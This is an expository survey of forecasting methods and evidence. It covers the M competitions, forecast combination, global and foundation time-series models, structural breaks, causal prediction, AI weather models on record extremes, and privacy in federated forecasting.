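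This trade-off between bias and variance is ordinary statistical theory, and it explains why fit and complexity are poor guides. So the failed expectations came partly from a careless reading of theory. But the baker still can't use the trade-off to pick a model with confidence, because the break-even point depends on the true difference between the two days, which she can't learn from four weeks of records.

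Forecasters choose models using rules of thumb with a theoretical basis. Akaike's information criterion, for example, adds a penalty for every parameter to a measure of fit. ARIMA models lost to exponential smoothing in the early comparisons. According to Makridakis and colleagues, they overtook it on the later competition data once forecasters used this criterion to select them. The models' early losses were therefore partly due to how forecasters chose among them.

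In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) measured how much larger forecast errors are when the right model is unknown. They generated 7,200 series of 24 to 200 observations from nine known processes and had each method forecast the next 12 values. On three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, an automatic procedure that chose the model's form from 24 observations had errors 10% to 14% higher than a version that was given the form and only estimated the parameters.

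Failures were larger on seasonal data. One process was a seasonal form of exponential smoothing, and 24 monthly observations covered only two yearly cycles. Automatic exponential smoothing could in principle choose the true model, but its error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Two cycles were too few to estimate a seasonal model, so the automatic procedure never chose one and underfitted the data. The seasonal naive forecast uses the yearly pattern without estimating anything. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that having enough data to estimate a model matters, as well as whether the model is correct.

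### The M competitions

In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society in London that simple exponential smoothing had beaten the Box–Jenkins approach, and that averages of several methods had beaten the individual methods. The statistician Maurice Priestley warned the audience not to "read too much into" the results. Makridakis responded to such doubts by running open competitions, in which experts forecast the same time series and the organisers compared the forecasts with data they had held back.

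| Competition | Series | Best method | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | Simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data | Absolute percentage error |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Theta | Symmetric percentage error |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | Symmetric percentage error and MASE |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Average of several tree-based machine-learning models | Weighted, scaled squared error |

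The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a method's average absolute error by that of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the historical data. M2 was a much smaller competition, and M6 later added investment decisions.

For twenty years, simple methods generally did better than complex ones. The Theta method, which won M3, amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a drift term, and it beat much more complicated entries, including a neural network. Machine learning also did poorly when researchers applied it to one series at a time. In a 2018 test on 1,045 monthly series from M3, the most accurate machine-learning method did worse than the least accurate statistical one.

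The pattern did not hold in M4, where Slawek Smyl's winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, and the runner-up, FFORMA, used machine learning to weight several standard methods. The M5 series were Walmart's daily sales at every level from one item in one shop to the total for ten shops. Most of the leading entries relied on LightGBM, a program that builds large numbers of decision trees. Many of the products sold nothing on most days, so the organisers used squared errors for scoring to avoid rewarding forecasts of zero.

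Makridakis and colleagues also compared old and new methods on the M1 data. The 1982 winner had a MASE of 1.46, compared with 1.79 for the naive forecast. Automatic ARIMA scored 1.38, automatic exponential smoothing 1.35, a plain average of those two 1.32, and FFORMA 1.28. From the 1982 winner to FFORMA, the error fell by 12% in 36 years. On the percentage error that the M1 organisers used, however, only FFORMA did better than the 1982 winner, with 15.9% against 17.0%. Theta, the winner of M3, scored 20.3% on the same data.

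Theorists had some grounds for calling the early studies badly designed. Gardner and Makridakis themselves complained that nobody could replicate some important studies, and that most studies made all their forecasts from a single date. They asked for hypotheses stated in advance, random samples of real data, and forecasts from successive dates. The competitions also hid what each series measured, so analysts could not use what they knew about the business behind it. Makridakis and colleagues accept that this may have favoured combinations over models chosen for individual series. This flaw affects how far the results apply outside the competitions, but it doesn't explain why sophisticated extrapolation lost to simple extrapolation when neither had any background information.

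No competition has produced a rule for matching models to series. Fildes and Petropoulos calculated in 2015 that always choosing the best model for each series in advance could cut errors by up to 30%, compared with using the best single model for every series.

### Why prediction intervals are too narrow

On the M1 and M3 data, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing produced 95% intervals that contained as few as 76.8% of outcomes. Makridakis and colleagues point out that the usual interval calculation assumes that the model is true, the estimated parameters are exact and the errors are normally distributed, although real errors often include more extreme values.

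The bakery example shows how much estimating a parameter can reduce coverage. If the baker forecasts Tuesday's sales from four Tuesdays, the forecast error has a variance of 36 + 9 = 45. A standard interval uses only the 36, so it extends 1.96 × 6 = 11.8 loaves either way and contains 92% of outcomes instead of 95%. Most of the gap between 95% and 76.8% must therefore have other causes, unless the histories are even shorter than the baker's.

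FFORMA came much closer, with average coverage of 94.5%. It combines other methods' intervals, using weights designed to give the right coverage without excessive width, rather than deriving intervals from an assumed process. This corrects the intervals in practice but doesn't explain how uncertain one should be about a model. Intervals can also be too wide. When Ebrahim and colleagues added a sudden jump in level to a simulated series, the standard methods' 80% intervals contained at least 96.6% of outcomes, because the jump had inflated the estimated variance.

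### Combining forecasts

Forecast combination is the most reliable finding of the competitions, and much of it follows from a short calculation. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. Giving the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w produces an error variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

If both variances are 4, the correlation is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the error variance of the combined forecast is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Averaging removes a quarter of the error variance, and nobody needs to know which forecaster is better. With m such forecasts the variance is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/m), which is 2.2 for ten forecasts and never falls below 2, because averaging can't remove the error that the forecasters share. Ten forecasters who use the same model and the same data share most of their error, so their average is hardly better than a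 single forecast.

The calculation also shows that averaging fails when one forecaster has the correct model and all the relevant information. That forecaster's error is only noise, while everyone else's error is the same noise plus an unrelated mistake. The best weight for the correct forecast is then 1, and averaging it with any of the others makes it worse.

*Foundation or Formula?* contains evidence of both situations in its comparison of automatic ARIMA with an average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta. ARIMA was usually more accurate on the simulated series, many of which came from ARIMA processes, though Theta's complete failure on one seasonal process also made the average less accurate. On 1,000 real monthly series from M4, the average was slightly more accurate than ARIMA.

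Harder to explain is why equal weights do so well. If the variances and the correlation are known, the best weights follow from the formula, and in theory they can't do worse than equal ones. In practice forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the simple average often wins, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, argue that the puzzle arises because the standard derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers. Estimated weights are random. If they are independent of the forecasts, their randomness adds

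var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

to the error variance, where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. If forecasters estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts, which is the usual case, the combination is generally also biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased.

If two forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5 and an error covariance of 2, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 3.2. Equal weights give 3.25, so the best weights reduce the error variance by only 0.05. Estimating the weights by regression from T past forecasts adds roughly 3.2/T to the error variance, so it takes about 64 past forecasts for the estimated weights to match equal weights. A company with monthly forecasts would need more than five years of stable records.

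Claeskens and colleagues also use their result to explain earlier findings by Smith and Wallis. Smith and Wallis advised forecasters who insist on estimating weights to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error. These weights are not optimal in theory, but they vary less because the forecaster has fewer quantities to estimate.

The explanation holds only when the best weights are close to equal or the record is short. If one forecaster is much worse than the others, the gain from giving that forecaster less weight soon exceeds the error added by estimating the weights. Theory now explains what forecasters had already found in practice and gives usable conditions, but this came decades after Bates and Granger published the formula for the best weights in 1969.

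### One model for many series

The traditional approach, called local, fits a separate model to each series. A global method fits one forecasting function to all the series. Forecasters long assumed that a global method made sense only for closely related series, such as sales of the same product in different shops. The leading entries in M4 were a surprise because they learned across a very mixed collection of series.

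Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explain why the series need not be similar. They first prove that a single function of a series' whole history can reproduce any set of local forecasts. The function can give different forecasts whenever two histories differ, and if they are identical, a local method would give both series the same forecast too. So a global method loses nothing in principle, though it may need a longer memory, because two series can agree in their latest values and differ earlier on.

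The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, and a giant lookup table would qualify. Their other result concerns how well a method's past accuracy carries over to new data. Suppose there are K independent series with N effective observations each, and errors lie between 0 and 1. If a method picks its forecasting functions from a total of C possibilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ

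error on new data < error on past data + √[(ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2NK].

A local method that chooses among 100 models for each of 1,000 series has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so ln C grows in proportion to the number of series and cancels the benefit of more data. For a global method, C stays the same as series are added, so the last term shrinks. A global model can therefore be far more complex than any one local model and still be less prone to overfitting than all the local models together. By the same reasoning, if each local model uses two past values, a global model for 1,000 series can use 2,000 past values and have the same guarantee.

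In tests on standard data sets, even deliberately naive global methods were often competitive with automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing, while using about a thousandth as many parameters. One of these methods was a linear regression on past values with no information about seasonality.

This is probably the best example of theory explaining a competition result, and it also implies that global models should be more complex and use data from further back. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better forecast. It also concerns the average over all the series, so the global method may still do badly on the one series a particular user cares about. The paper appeared after M4. Machine-learning researchers had studied learning several tasks together since the 1990s, but it was the competition that convinced forecasters.

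### Time series foundation models

Researchers call a foundation model's forecasts "zero-shot" if nobody has adjusted the model's parameters to the series being forecast. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that zero-shot systems can still differ in the information they use. One may use only the history of the series, while another may also look up similar series in a database.

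The leading model of late 2026 is Google's TimesFM-3, which Jain and Sen (2026) introduced on 31 August. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. The model cuts each series into blocks of 32 observations. Some layers relate a block to earlier blocks of the same series, and others relate it to blocks of other series from the same period. The model then predicts nine quantiles for every step of the forecast horizon at once. Google reports that it ranks first among pretrained models on the public benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME.

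According to *TW3Cast* (2026), 129 entries had results for all 97 parts of the GIFT-Eval benchmark on 14 September 2026. On fev-bench, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two versions of Amazon's Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods. The TabPFN-3.5 model, which was built for ordinary data tables and not tuned for time series, ranks sixth.

Statistical methods were well behind on *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 100 tasks from areas such as energy, retail and cloud computing. The point forecasts of Chronos-2, then the leader, had errors 35.5% below those of the seasonal naive forecast. The reduction was 23.7% for CatBoost, a tree-based method trained separately on each task, and 16.4% for a combination of statistical methods. Chronos-2 thus had about 23% less error than the statistical combination, and it was much faster,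 taking 0.8 seconds per 100 series instead of 147.

The advantage almost disappears on other data. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 was less than 1% better than an average of three classical methods on the 1,000 monthly M4 series, and worse than the four best entries in the 2018 competition. They also tested it on 101 American macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had a lower average MASE than TimesFM-3 (0.54 against 0.61), but the difference was not statistically significant.

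The contrast could arise partly because some models saw benchmark data in training, although Shchur and colleagues replace the scores on tasks where developers report an overlap. The mix of data probably matters more. ARIMA and exponential smoothing suit monthly, quarterly and yearly series best, but only seven of the 96 data sets in fev-bench are monthly, while 22 are hourly.

Explanatory variables also improved accuracy. On the 42 tasks with variables that change over time, such as promotions, Chronos-2's quantile forecasts improved on the seasonal naive forecast by 47.0% with those variables and by 40.9% without them. This gives some late support to the old expectation about econometric models, but only limited support, because a shop knows its own promotion schedule in advance, while an economist usually has to forecast the explanatory variables as well.

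The length of the available history also affects how the methods compare. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave every method only the last 24 months of the M4 series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, the classical average 1.10 and ARIMA 1.18. With full histories, TimesFM-3 and the classical average tied at 0.93. The bias-variance trade-off predicts this pattern, because what a model has learned from other series is most useful when a series has little history of its own.

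The results on simulated series support the same conclusion. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case. But on series from a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's once the data covered four or more yearly cycles.

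Foundation models also make mistakes that a simple method would avoid. In one simulation, a series had levelled off near 200 and stayed there, but TimesFM-3 on average forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Two other foundation models also forecast declines. For products with occasional, unpredictable sales, TimesFM-3's forecast quantiles were no better than the quantiles of past sales. Its 80% intervals still covered too few outcomes, containing 76.5% of them on the M4 series.

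### What theory explains about them

Montero-Manso and Hyndman's results made the success of foundation models less surprising. In 2020, some years before the first TimesFM model, they had recommended large, complex global models with long memories. How much their bound guarantees for TimesFM-3 depends on how many time points count as independent observations. With 64 bits for each of the model's 330 million parameters and a trillion independent time points, the last term of the bound is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a meaningful guarantee. But neighbouring points in a series are far from independent. If only one in a hundred counts as a separate observation, the term rises to 0.86 and the guarantee is nearly worthless. The bound also applies only to new data from the processes behind the training series, while users apply these models to series from anywhere.

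No one can yet say which foundation model suits which series, either. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, tested seven leading models on benchmark series in which they had strengthened one feature at a time, such as the trend or the seasonal pattern. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate for at least five of the eight features on every dataset. When the trend was made steeper, though, a simple straight-line extrapolation tracked the change better than any of the seven models. This test favours straight lines because the added trend was itself straight, but the models' weak response is still informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to pull forecasts towards the average.

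They then checked whether results for a particular feature help in choosing a model for new data with that feature. A shortlist of three models based on overall accuracy included the best model in 138 of 211 cases. Shortlists based on how well models responded to the feature included the best model in 145 cases.

Ebrahim and colleagues test more directly what forecasters can predict, because they wrote down five hypotheses before making any forecasts. They expected classical methods to win when a classical model described the true process, most clearly on short series, but TimesFM-3 did better on the shortest series. They expected the average of the classical forecasts to beat each of its members, but ARIMA beat it. They expected both kinds of method to produce intervals that were too narrow, with TimesFM-3's getting worse at longer horizons, but this did not happen over 12 steps. Their other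 two hypotheses, about series that no classical model describes and series with changing volatility, were partly right.

Later they tried to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on each real M4 series. They based each prediction on the results for the ten simulated series most similar to the real one in trend, seasonality and two other features. The correlation between the predicted and actual advantage was 0.06.

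## Forecasting when conditions change

A model's past results indicate its future accuracy only if the process behind the data stays much the same, and most guarantees in forecasting theory assume that it does. The bound for global models applies only to new data from the processes that produced the training series. The formula for the best weights for combining forecasts assumes that the forecasters' errors keep the same variances and correlation. Makridakis and colleagues blame the early faith in sophisticated models partly on a false assumption that patterns stay constant.

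A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, such as a competitor opening across the street from the bakery. The econometrician David Hendry argues in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (2017) that breaks that shift the level of a series make five related theorems irrelevant to the real world, including the basic theorem that the mean minimises expected squared error. That theorem is still true after a shift, but it refers to the mean of the new distribution, and a forecaster who did not foresee the shift can only calculate the mean of the old one.

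In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2008), Hendry calls forecasting theory "reasonably well developed" for an unchanging world in which the model matches the mechanism that generates the data. He adds that less is known about forecasting with a wrong model in a changing world, which is the situation every economic forecaster faces.

### Where forecast errors come from

Hendry and Michael Clements developed a taxonomy of forecast errors for this situation. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) describe forecasters who use wrong models without knowing it, estimate them from mismeasured data and face sudden changes of level.

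The taxonomy is easiest to follow for a series that tends to return to a long-run mean μ. If the latest value is y, the next one is μ + ρ(y − μ) + ε, where ρ is the persistence, or the share of a deviation that survives to the next period, and ε is a random shock. The forecaster has estimates μ̂ and ρ̂ and a first measurement ỹ of the latest value. Then the mean and persistence change to μ* and ρ*. The forecast error is the sum of six parts:

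| Source | Contribution to the error | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the long-run mean | (1 − ρ*)(μ* − μ) | Not zero |
| Change in persistence | (ρ* − ρ)(y − μ) | Zero if the mean has not moved |
| Wrong estimate of the mean | (1 − ρ)(μ − μ̂) | Small with a long record |
| Wrong estimate of persistence | (ρ − ρ̂)(y − μ̂) | Close to zero |
| Mismeasured latest value | ρ̂(y − ỹ) | Zero unless first figures are biased |
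| Random shock | ε | Zero |

Suppose a model has a mean of 10 and a persistence of 0.8, and both were correct until the mean rose to 20. Once the series has settled at 20, the model forecasts 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 18 for the next period. Its forecasts stay 2 too low on average because it treats the new level as a temporary deviation. The naive forecast is 20 and has no bias. The model does worse further ahead, forecasting 13.3 for five periods ahead and 10.7 for twelve, while the naive forecast is still 20.

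A change in persistence does less harm. If ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the mean stays at 10, the model overestimates how long each deviation will last. Deviations above and below the mean are equally common, so the forecasts remain unbiased, but their expected squared error rises by 19%.

Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion without tying the taxonomy to a particular model. Shifts in means and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure, where errors persist in the same direction, and the other sources seem to pose fewer problems. In any single period, the random shock may well be larger than the bias. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, gives five-year forecasts of British productivity as an example. It attributes such systematic errors to models that keep forecasting a return to the mean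 or trend from before the shift.

### Remedies and their costs

Forecasters can make a model recover faster after a break, but each remedy reduces accuracy when nothing has changed. The table gives expected squared errors for one-step forecasts in the example above, assuming random shocks with a variance of 9.

| Forecast | No shift | Series settled at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | 13 |
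| Naive forecast | 10 | 10 |
| Model plus its last error | 18 | 18 |
| Model plus half its last error | 11.25 | 12.25 |
| Model plus the average of its last four errors | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Intercept correction adds recent errors to a forecast. If the model was 2 too low last time, the forecaster raises the next forecast from 18 to 20. But the last error also contains that period's random shock, which the correction carries into the new forecast. Correcting for the full last error is therefore worse here than leaving the broken model alone. An average of four errors contains less noise, but the correction then takes four periods to adjust fully.

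*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports simulations of a similar correction, which subtracts part of the last error from the current error of an equally weighted combination. The correction helps when errors persist from one period to the next, but otherwise adds noise. Subtracting half of the last error reduces the error variance only if the correlation between successive errors exceeds 0.25.

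Differencing means modelling changes in a series instead of its level. In the example it turns out to be the same as a full intercept correction. The model's forecast is 2 + 0.8 times the latest value, and adding its last error gives

latest value + 0.8 × (latest value − previous value).

The long-run mean has dropped out, so a shift in it can no longer cause a lasting bias. Leaving out the second term as well gives the naive forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues note that several such transformations reduce standard economic models to naive devices that are often hard to beat. This is because such forecasts contain no estimate of the long-run mean that could be wrong. But if the shocks in the example had a standard deviation above 6, the original model would beat the naive forecast even after the shift.

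A third remedy is to estimate the model from recent data only. Suppose a new office block raised the bakery's average Tuesday sales from 50 to 56 loaves four weeks ago, and sales vary around the average with a variance of 36. Averaging the last 20 Tuesdays gives a forecast that is 4.8 loaves too low on average, with an expected squared error of 60.8. Averaging only the last four removes the bias and reduces the error to 45. Averaging the last five reduces it slightly further, to 44.6, because one outdated observation adds little bias and reduces the noise. If sales had risen by only two loaves, the 20-week average would have had a lower expected squared error than the four-week average, 40.4 against 45. The baker would need to know the date and size of the change to choose the best number of weeks, but it is hard to estimate either accurately from four noisy observations.

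Prediction intervals can also adapt when a series' errors change over time. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that, after every outcome, adjusts the quantile of past errors used to set the next interval. If the forecaster wants 10% of outcomes to fall outside the interval and uses a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the miss rate used to choose that quantile by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.5 points, so nine hits offset one miss.

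The share of misses approaches 10% in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, with or without breaks. If the working rate starts at 10%, the share of misses must be within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts. After 100 forecasts the bound is 19 points, which is too loose to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so a forecaster could meet it by repeatedly issuing nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one.

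None of these methods predicts a break. In the first period after the mean rises, the model and the naive forecast are both 2 too low on average. The naive forecast's bias then shrinks by a fifth each period, while the model's stays the same. In their second book on forecasting, Clements and Hendry cover both differencing and intercept corrections, and ask why some practices work despite lacking formal support from theory. The taxonomy explains much of why these two work.

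### Whether causal knowledge is the cure

Even a forecaster who understands the causes may need such repairs, according to Hendry and Mizon (2012). They argue that understanding an economy is essential for policy advice but not necessarily for accurate forecasts. Structural models, which represent the economy's mechanisms, have a major role at most central banks, yet almost none forecast the 2008 financial crisis. A model can also forecast badly and still be useful for policy. In the example, the persistence of 0.8 is still correct after the mean has shifted, so the model still shows how quickly the effect of a temporary shock fades.

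"Cause" has two meanings in this debate. In Clive Granger's sense, one series causes another if including its past values gives better forecasts than using the other's past alone. In Judea Pearl's sense, a variable is a cause if intervening to change it would change the outcome. A falling barometer causes rain in Granger's sense because it improves the forecast, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. Makridakis and colleagues consider Granger's test useful for finding predictors such as promotions. In 2020, they wrote that researchers had yet to evaluate Pearl's theoretical developments empirically.

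A variable that doesn't cause an outcome can predict it better than one that does. Suppose health officials want to estimate this week's flu cases before the official count arrives. Last week's infections cause this week's, and a forecast from them has an error variance of 4. Web searches for flu symptoms are an effect of the illness, but they track the current number of cases with an error variance of only 1. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two gives the searches a weight of 0.8 and has an error variance of 0.8, a fifth of the variance from using last week's infections alone.

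Now suppose that alarming news coverage makes healthy people search too, which adds 5 to the search figure. The combination is then 4 too high, and its expected squared error rises to 16.8, while the causal forecast's stays at 4. The barometer fails in the same way if someone carries it up a mountain. The combination is still the better forecast if the distortion in the search figure is below about 2.2, so the right choice depends on how much searches might change for reasons unrelated to flu.

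In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a way to look for stable predictors. It needs data from several settings, such as towns, where conditions differed. For every subset of the predictors, it tests whether the relation with the target, including the spread of the remaining errors, is the same in all settings. It keeps only the predictors that appear in every subset that passes. If news coverage had differed enough between towns, the method would drop the searches and keep last week's infections. With few settings or small differences between them, it may keep nothing.

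The method assumes that the mechanism producing the target is the same in every setting, though anything else may differ. Causal knowledge therefore protects a forecast against changes in its predictors, but not against changes in how the target responds to them. This limits the method's use against the breaks Clements and Hendry describe. A new flu strain that spreads faster changes the mechanism, as does a shift in the long-run mean of an economic series. After such a change, even the complete set of true causes no longer predicts the target in the same way.

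Even when the predictors change, a forecast based only on causes is not always best. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al., 2021) uses variables from outside the system, called anchors, that shift the predictors. It adds a penalty for errors that the anchors can explain, and a stronger penalty protects against larger shifts of the kinds already seen in the data. If officials want protection against distortions of up to 3 in the flu example, the best weight on searches is 0.29. The expected squared error is then at most 2.9, compared with 4 for the causal forecast and up to 6.6 for the original combination. The causal forecast is the safest choice only if the distortion could be arbitrarily large. To choose the penalty, forecasters must therefore decide in advance how much conditions might change.

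### Tourists and electricity

In the 2010 tourism forecasting competition, pure time series methods, which used only the history of tourism itself, were more accurate than models with explanatory variables (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011, *The tourism forecasting competition*). These variables included price levels in the tourists' home countries relative to those at their destinations, which ought to affect travel. The competition used 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies.

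The organisers also compared ex-ante and ex-post forecasts from the same models. Ex-ante forecasts use forecasts of the explanatory variables, as a real forecaster must, while ex-post forecasts use the actual values. The ex-ante forecasts were better, even though knowing the actual values should have given the ex-post forecasts an advantage. Makridakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship between tourism and the explanatory variables had changed.

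Correct information can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model has learned that a 1% rise in prices reduces arrivals by 2%, but travellers have stopped responding to prices. If prices then rise by 5%, the ex-post forecast wrongly predicts a 10% fall in arrivals. An ex-ante forecast that assumed steady prices avoids this error. Models with parameters that changed over time were more accurate than models with fixed ones, which also suggests that the relationship changed. They were still less accurate than pure time series methods, so poor forecasts of the explanatory variables were probably part of the problem too. Other researchers can't examine this much further because the explanatory variables are not available for reuse, according to *Tourism competition data* (2016).

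Explanatory variables work well for forecasting electricity demand. Demand tends to be lowest at around 20 °C and rises when people use air conditioning on hot days and heating on cold days. Weather services forecast temperature accurately a few days ahead, and people's need for heating and cooling changes little from one week to the next. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that explanatory variables are worth using only when forecasters can predict them accurately and the relationship is likely to last. They think electricity demand meets both conditions and tourism meets neither. This advice is sensible, but forecasters can check only how accurate past temperature forecasts were, and must use judgement to decide whether the relationship will last.

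### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting allows a different test, because the laws of physics stay the same while the atmosphere reaches states outside the range of past data. Physics-based models solve equations that apply equally at 30 °C and 45 °C. AI weather models learn from several decades of past weather, so they might fail when the weather breaks a record.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) released the first systematic comparison in August 2025 and published it in a journal in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond every value for that month in the 1979 to 2017 data. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same weather events. Across all conditions, the AI models GraphCast,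 Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly all horizons. The more a heat record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it.

Research from 2026 has cast doubt on this interpretation. The three AI models issue point forecasts. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather. Even a perfect forecast of the mean or median will have large errors on days selected because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose the correct distribution for tomorrow's high is normal, with a mean and median of 38 °C and a standard deviation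 of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. On days that break the record, a forecast of 38 °C will be 3.1 °C too low on average. On days that break it by more than 2 °C, the forecast will be 4.7 °C too low on average. Errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken therefore don't establish that a model cannot extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that HRES also did better on cases selected because both models forecast a record, and in a comparison that counted false alarms. But they generally judged each model against its own reference data. For the AI models this was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and for HRES it was the Centre's estimate of current conditions. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020, judging all the models against the same reference data. In two-day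 forecasts of heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against the Centre's estimate. For wind records, HRES was better against both.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same statistical method to convert each model's point forecasts into predictive distributions. After conversion, the GraphCast and FuXi forecasts were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including for records. The conversion used the same data as the evaluation, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, but a user at the time may not have been able to extract all of it.

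Newer AI models produce predictive distributions themselves. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score for record heat than the Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations. Standard statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by only 14%. Depending on the forecast horizon, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

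The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and the Centre's estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score for records. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and WeatherNext 2 was still 10% better three days ahead. This is good evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, though it covers only one year.

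Evidence for other kinds of extremes is weaker. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the 2022 records. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at the record threshold, but one did worse on wind, and two others lost their advantage in ten-day forecasts of extreme wind records. Much of the improvement on heat, including about 99% of it for WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, came from giving less probability to records that did not occur. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it does not show that a model better predicts the records that do occur.

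Forecasts of tropical cyclones show a similar split between location and strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble's wind forecasts were closer.

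Forecasting a local record is also a limited test of extrapolation, because temperatures that are new to London may be ordinary in Madrid and so already appear in worldwide training data. A stricter test is to remove the strongest events everywhere from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this with tropical cyclones. The resulting AI model could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class.

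## Data that are privately owned, revised or already seen

Useful data often belong to a competitor. A wind farm's output an hour from now depends partly on the wind now reaching farms upwind, but the companies that own those farms may refuse to share their measurements even if pooling them would help everyone. Gonçalves, Bessa and Pinson (2020), in *A critical overview of privacy-preserving approaches for collaborative forecasting*, forecast the output of 44 small solar generators in Évora, Portugal, an hour ahead, first from each generator's own past output and then from the past output of all 44. Pooling the data cut the average absolute error by at least 10% for 33 of the generators.

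Retailers and their suppliers have a similar reason to share sales figures and promotion plans. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, many schemes to share these data have never got beyond a pilot, partly because the companies do not trust one another.

### Learning without pooling data

Federated learning lets several owners fit one model while each keeps its data on its own computers. It is simplest when the owners record the same variables for different cases, as hospitals do for their patients:

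1. A central server sends the current model to every owner.
2. Each owner adjusts the model's parameters to fit its own data better.
3. The owners send back the adjusted parameters, but not the data.
4. The server averages the parameters and starts again, until they stop changing.

Solar generators are harder because each owner holds a different variable for the same hours, so there are no common parameters to average. Instead, each owner calculates how much its data contribute to everyone's forecasts and sends the results to the server. The server adds them up, compares the totals with actual output and returns a correction, which the owners use to update their coefficients. In simulations by Gonçalves and colleagues, the coefficients settled after about 50 rounds.

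Nobody sends raw data, but the contributions can still give the data away. Suppose n owners each use p past values at T points in time. In every round, an owner sends the server Tn numbers. The server does not know the owner's Tp data values, which stay the same, or its pn coefficients, which change each round. After k rounds, it has at least as many equations as unknowns if

Tnk ≥ Tp + pnk.

With ten owners, three past values and 20,000 time points, one round provides enough equations. A rival owner, who sees only the server's corrections, has enough after five rounds. The equations may still be impossible to solve, because they are nonlinear and because doubling a series while halving its coefficients leaves the contributions unchanged. But since they might be solved, keeping raw data with their owners does not prove that the data are private.

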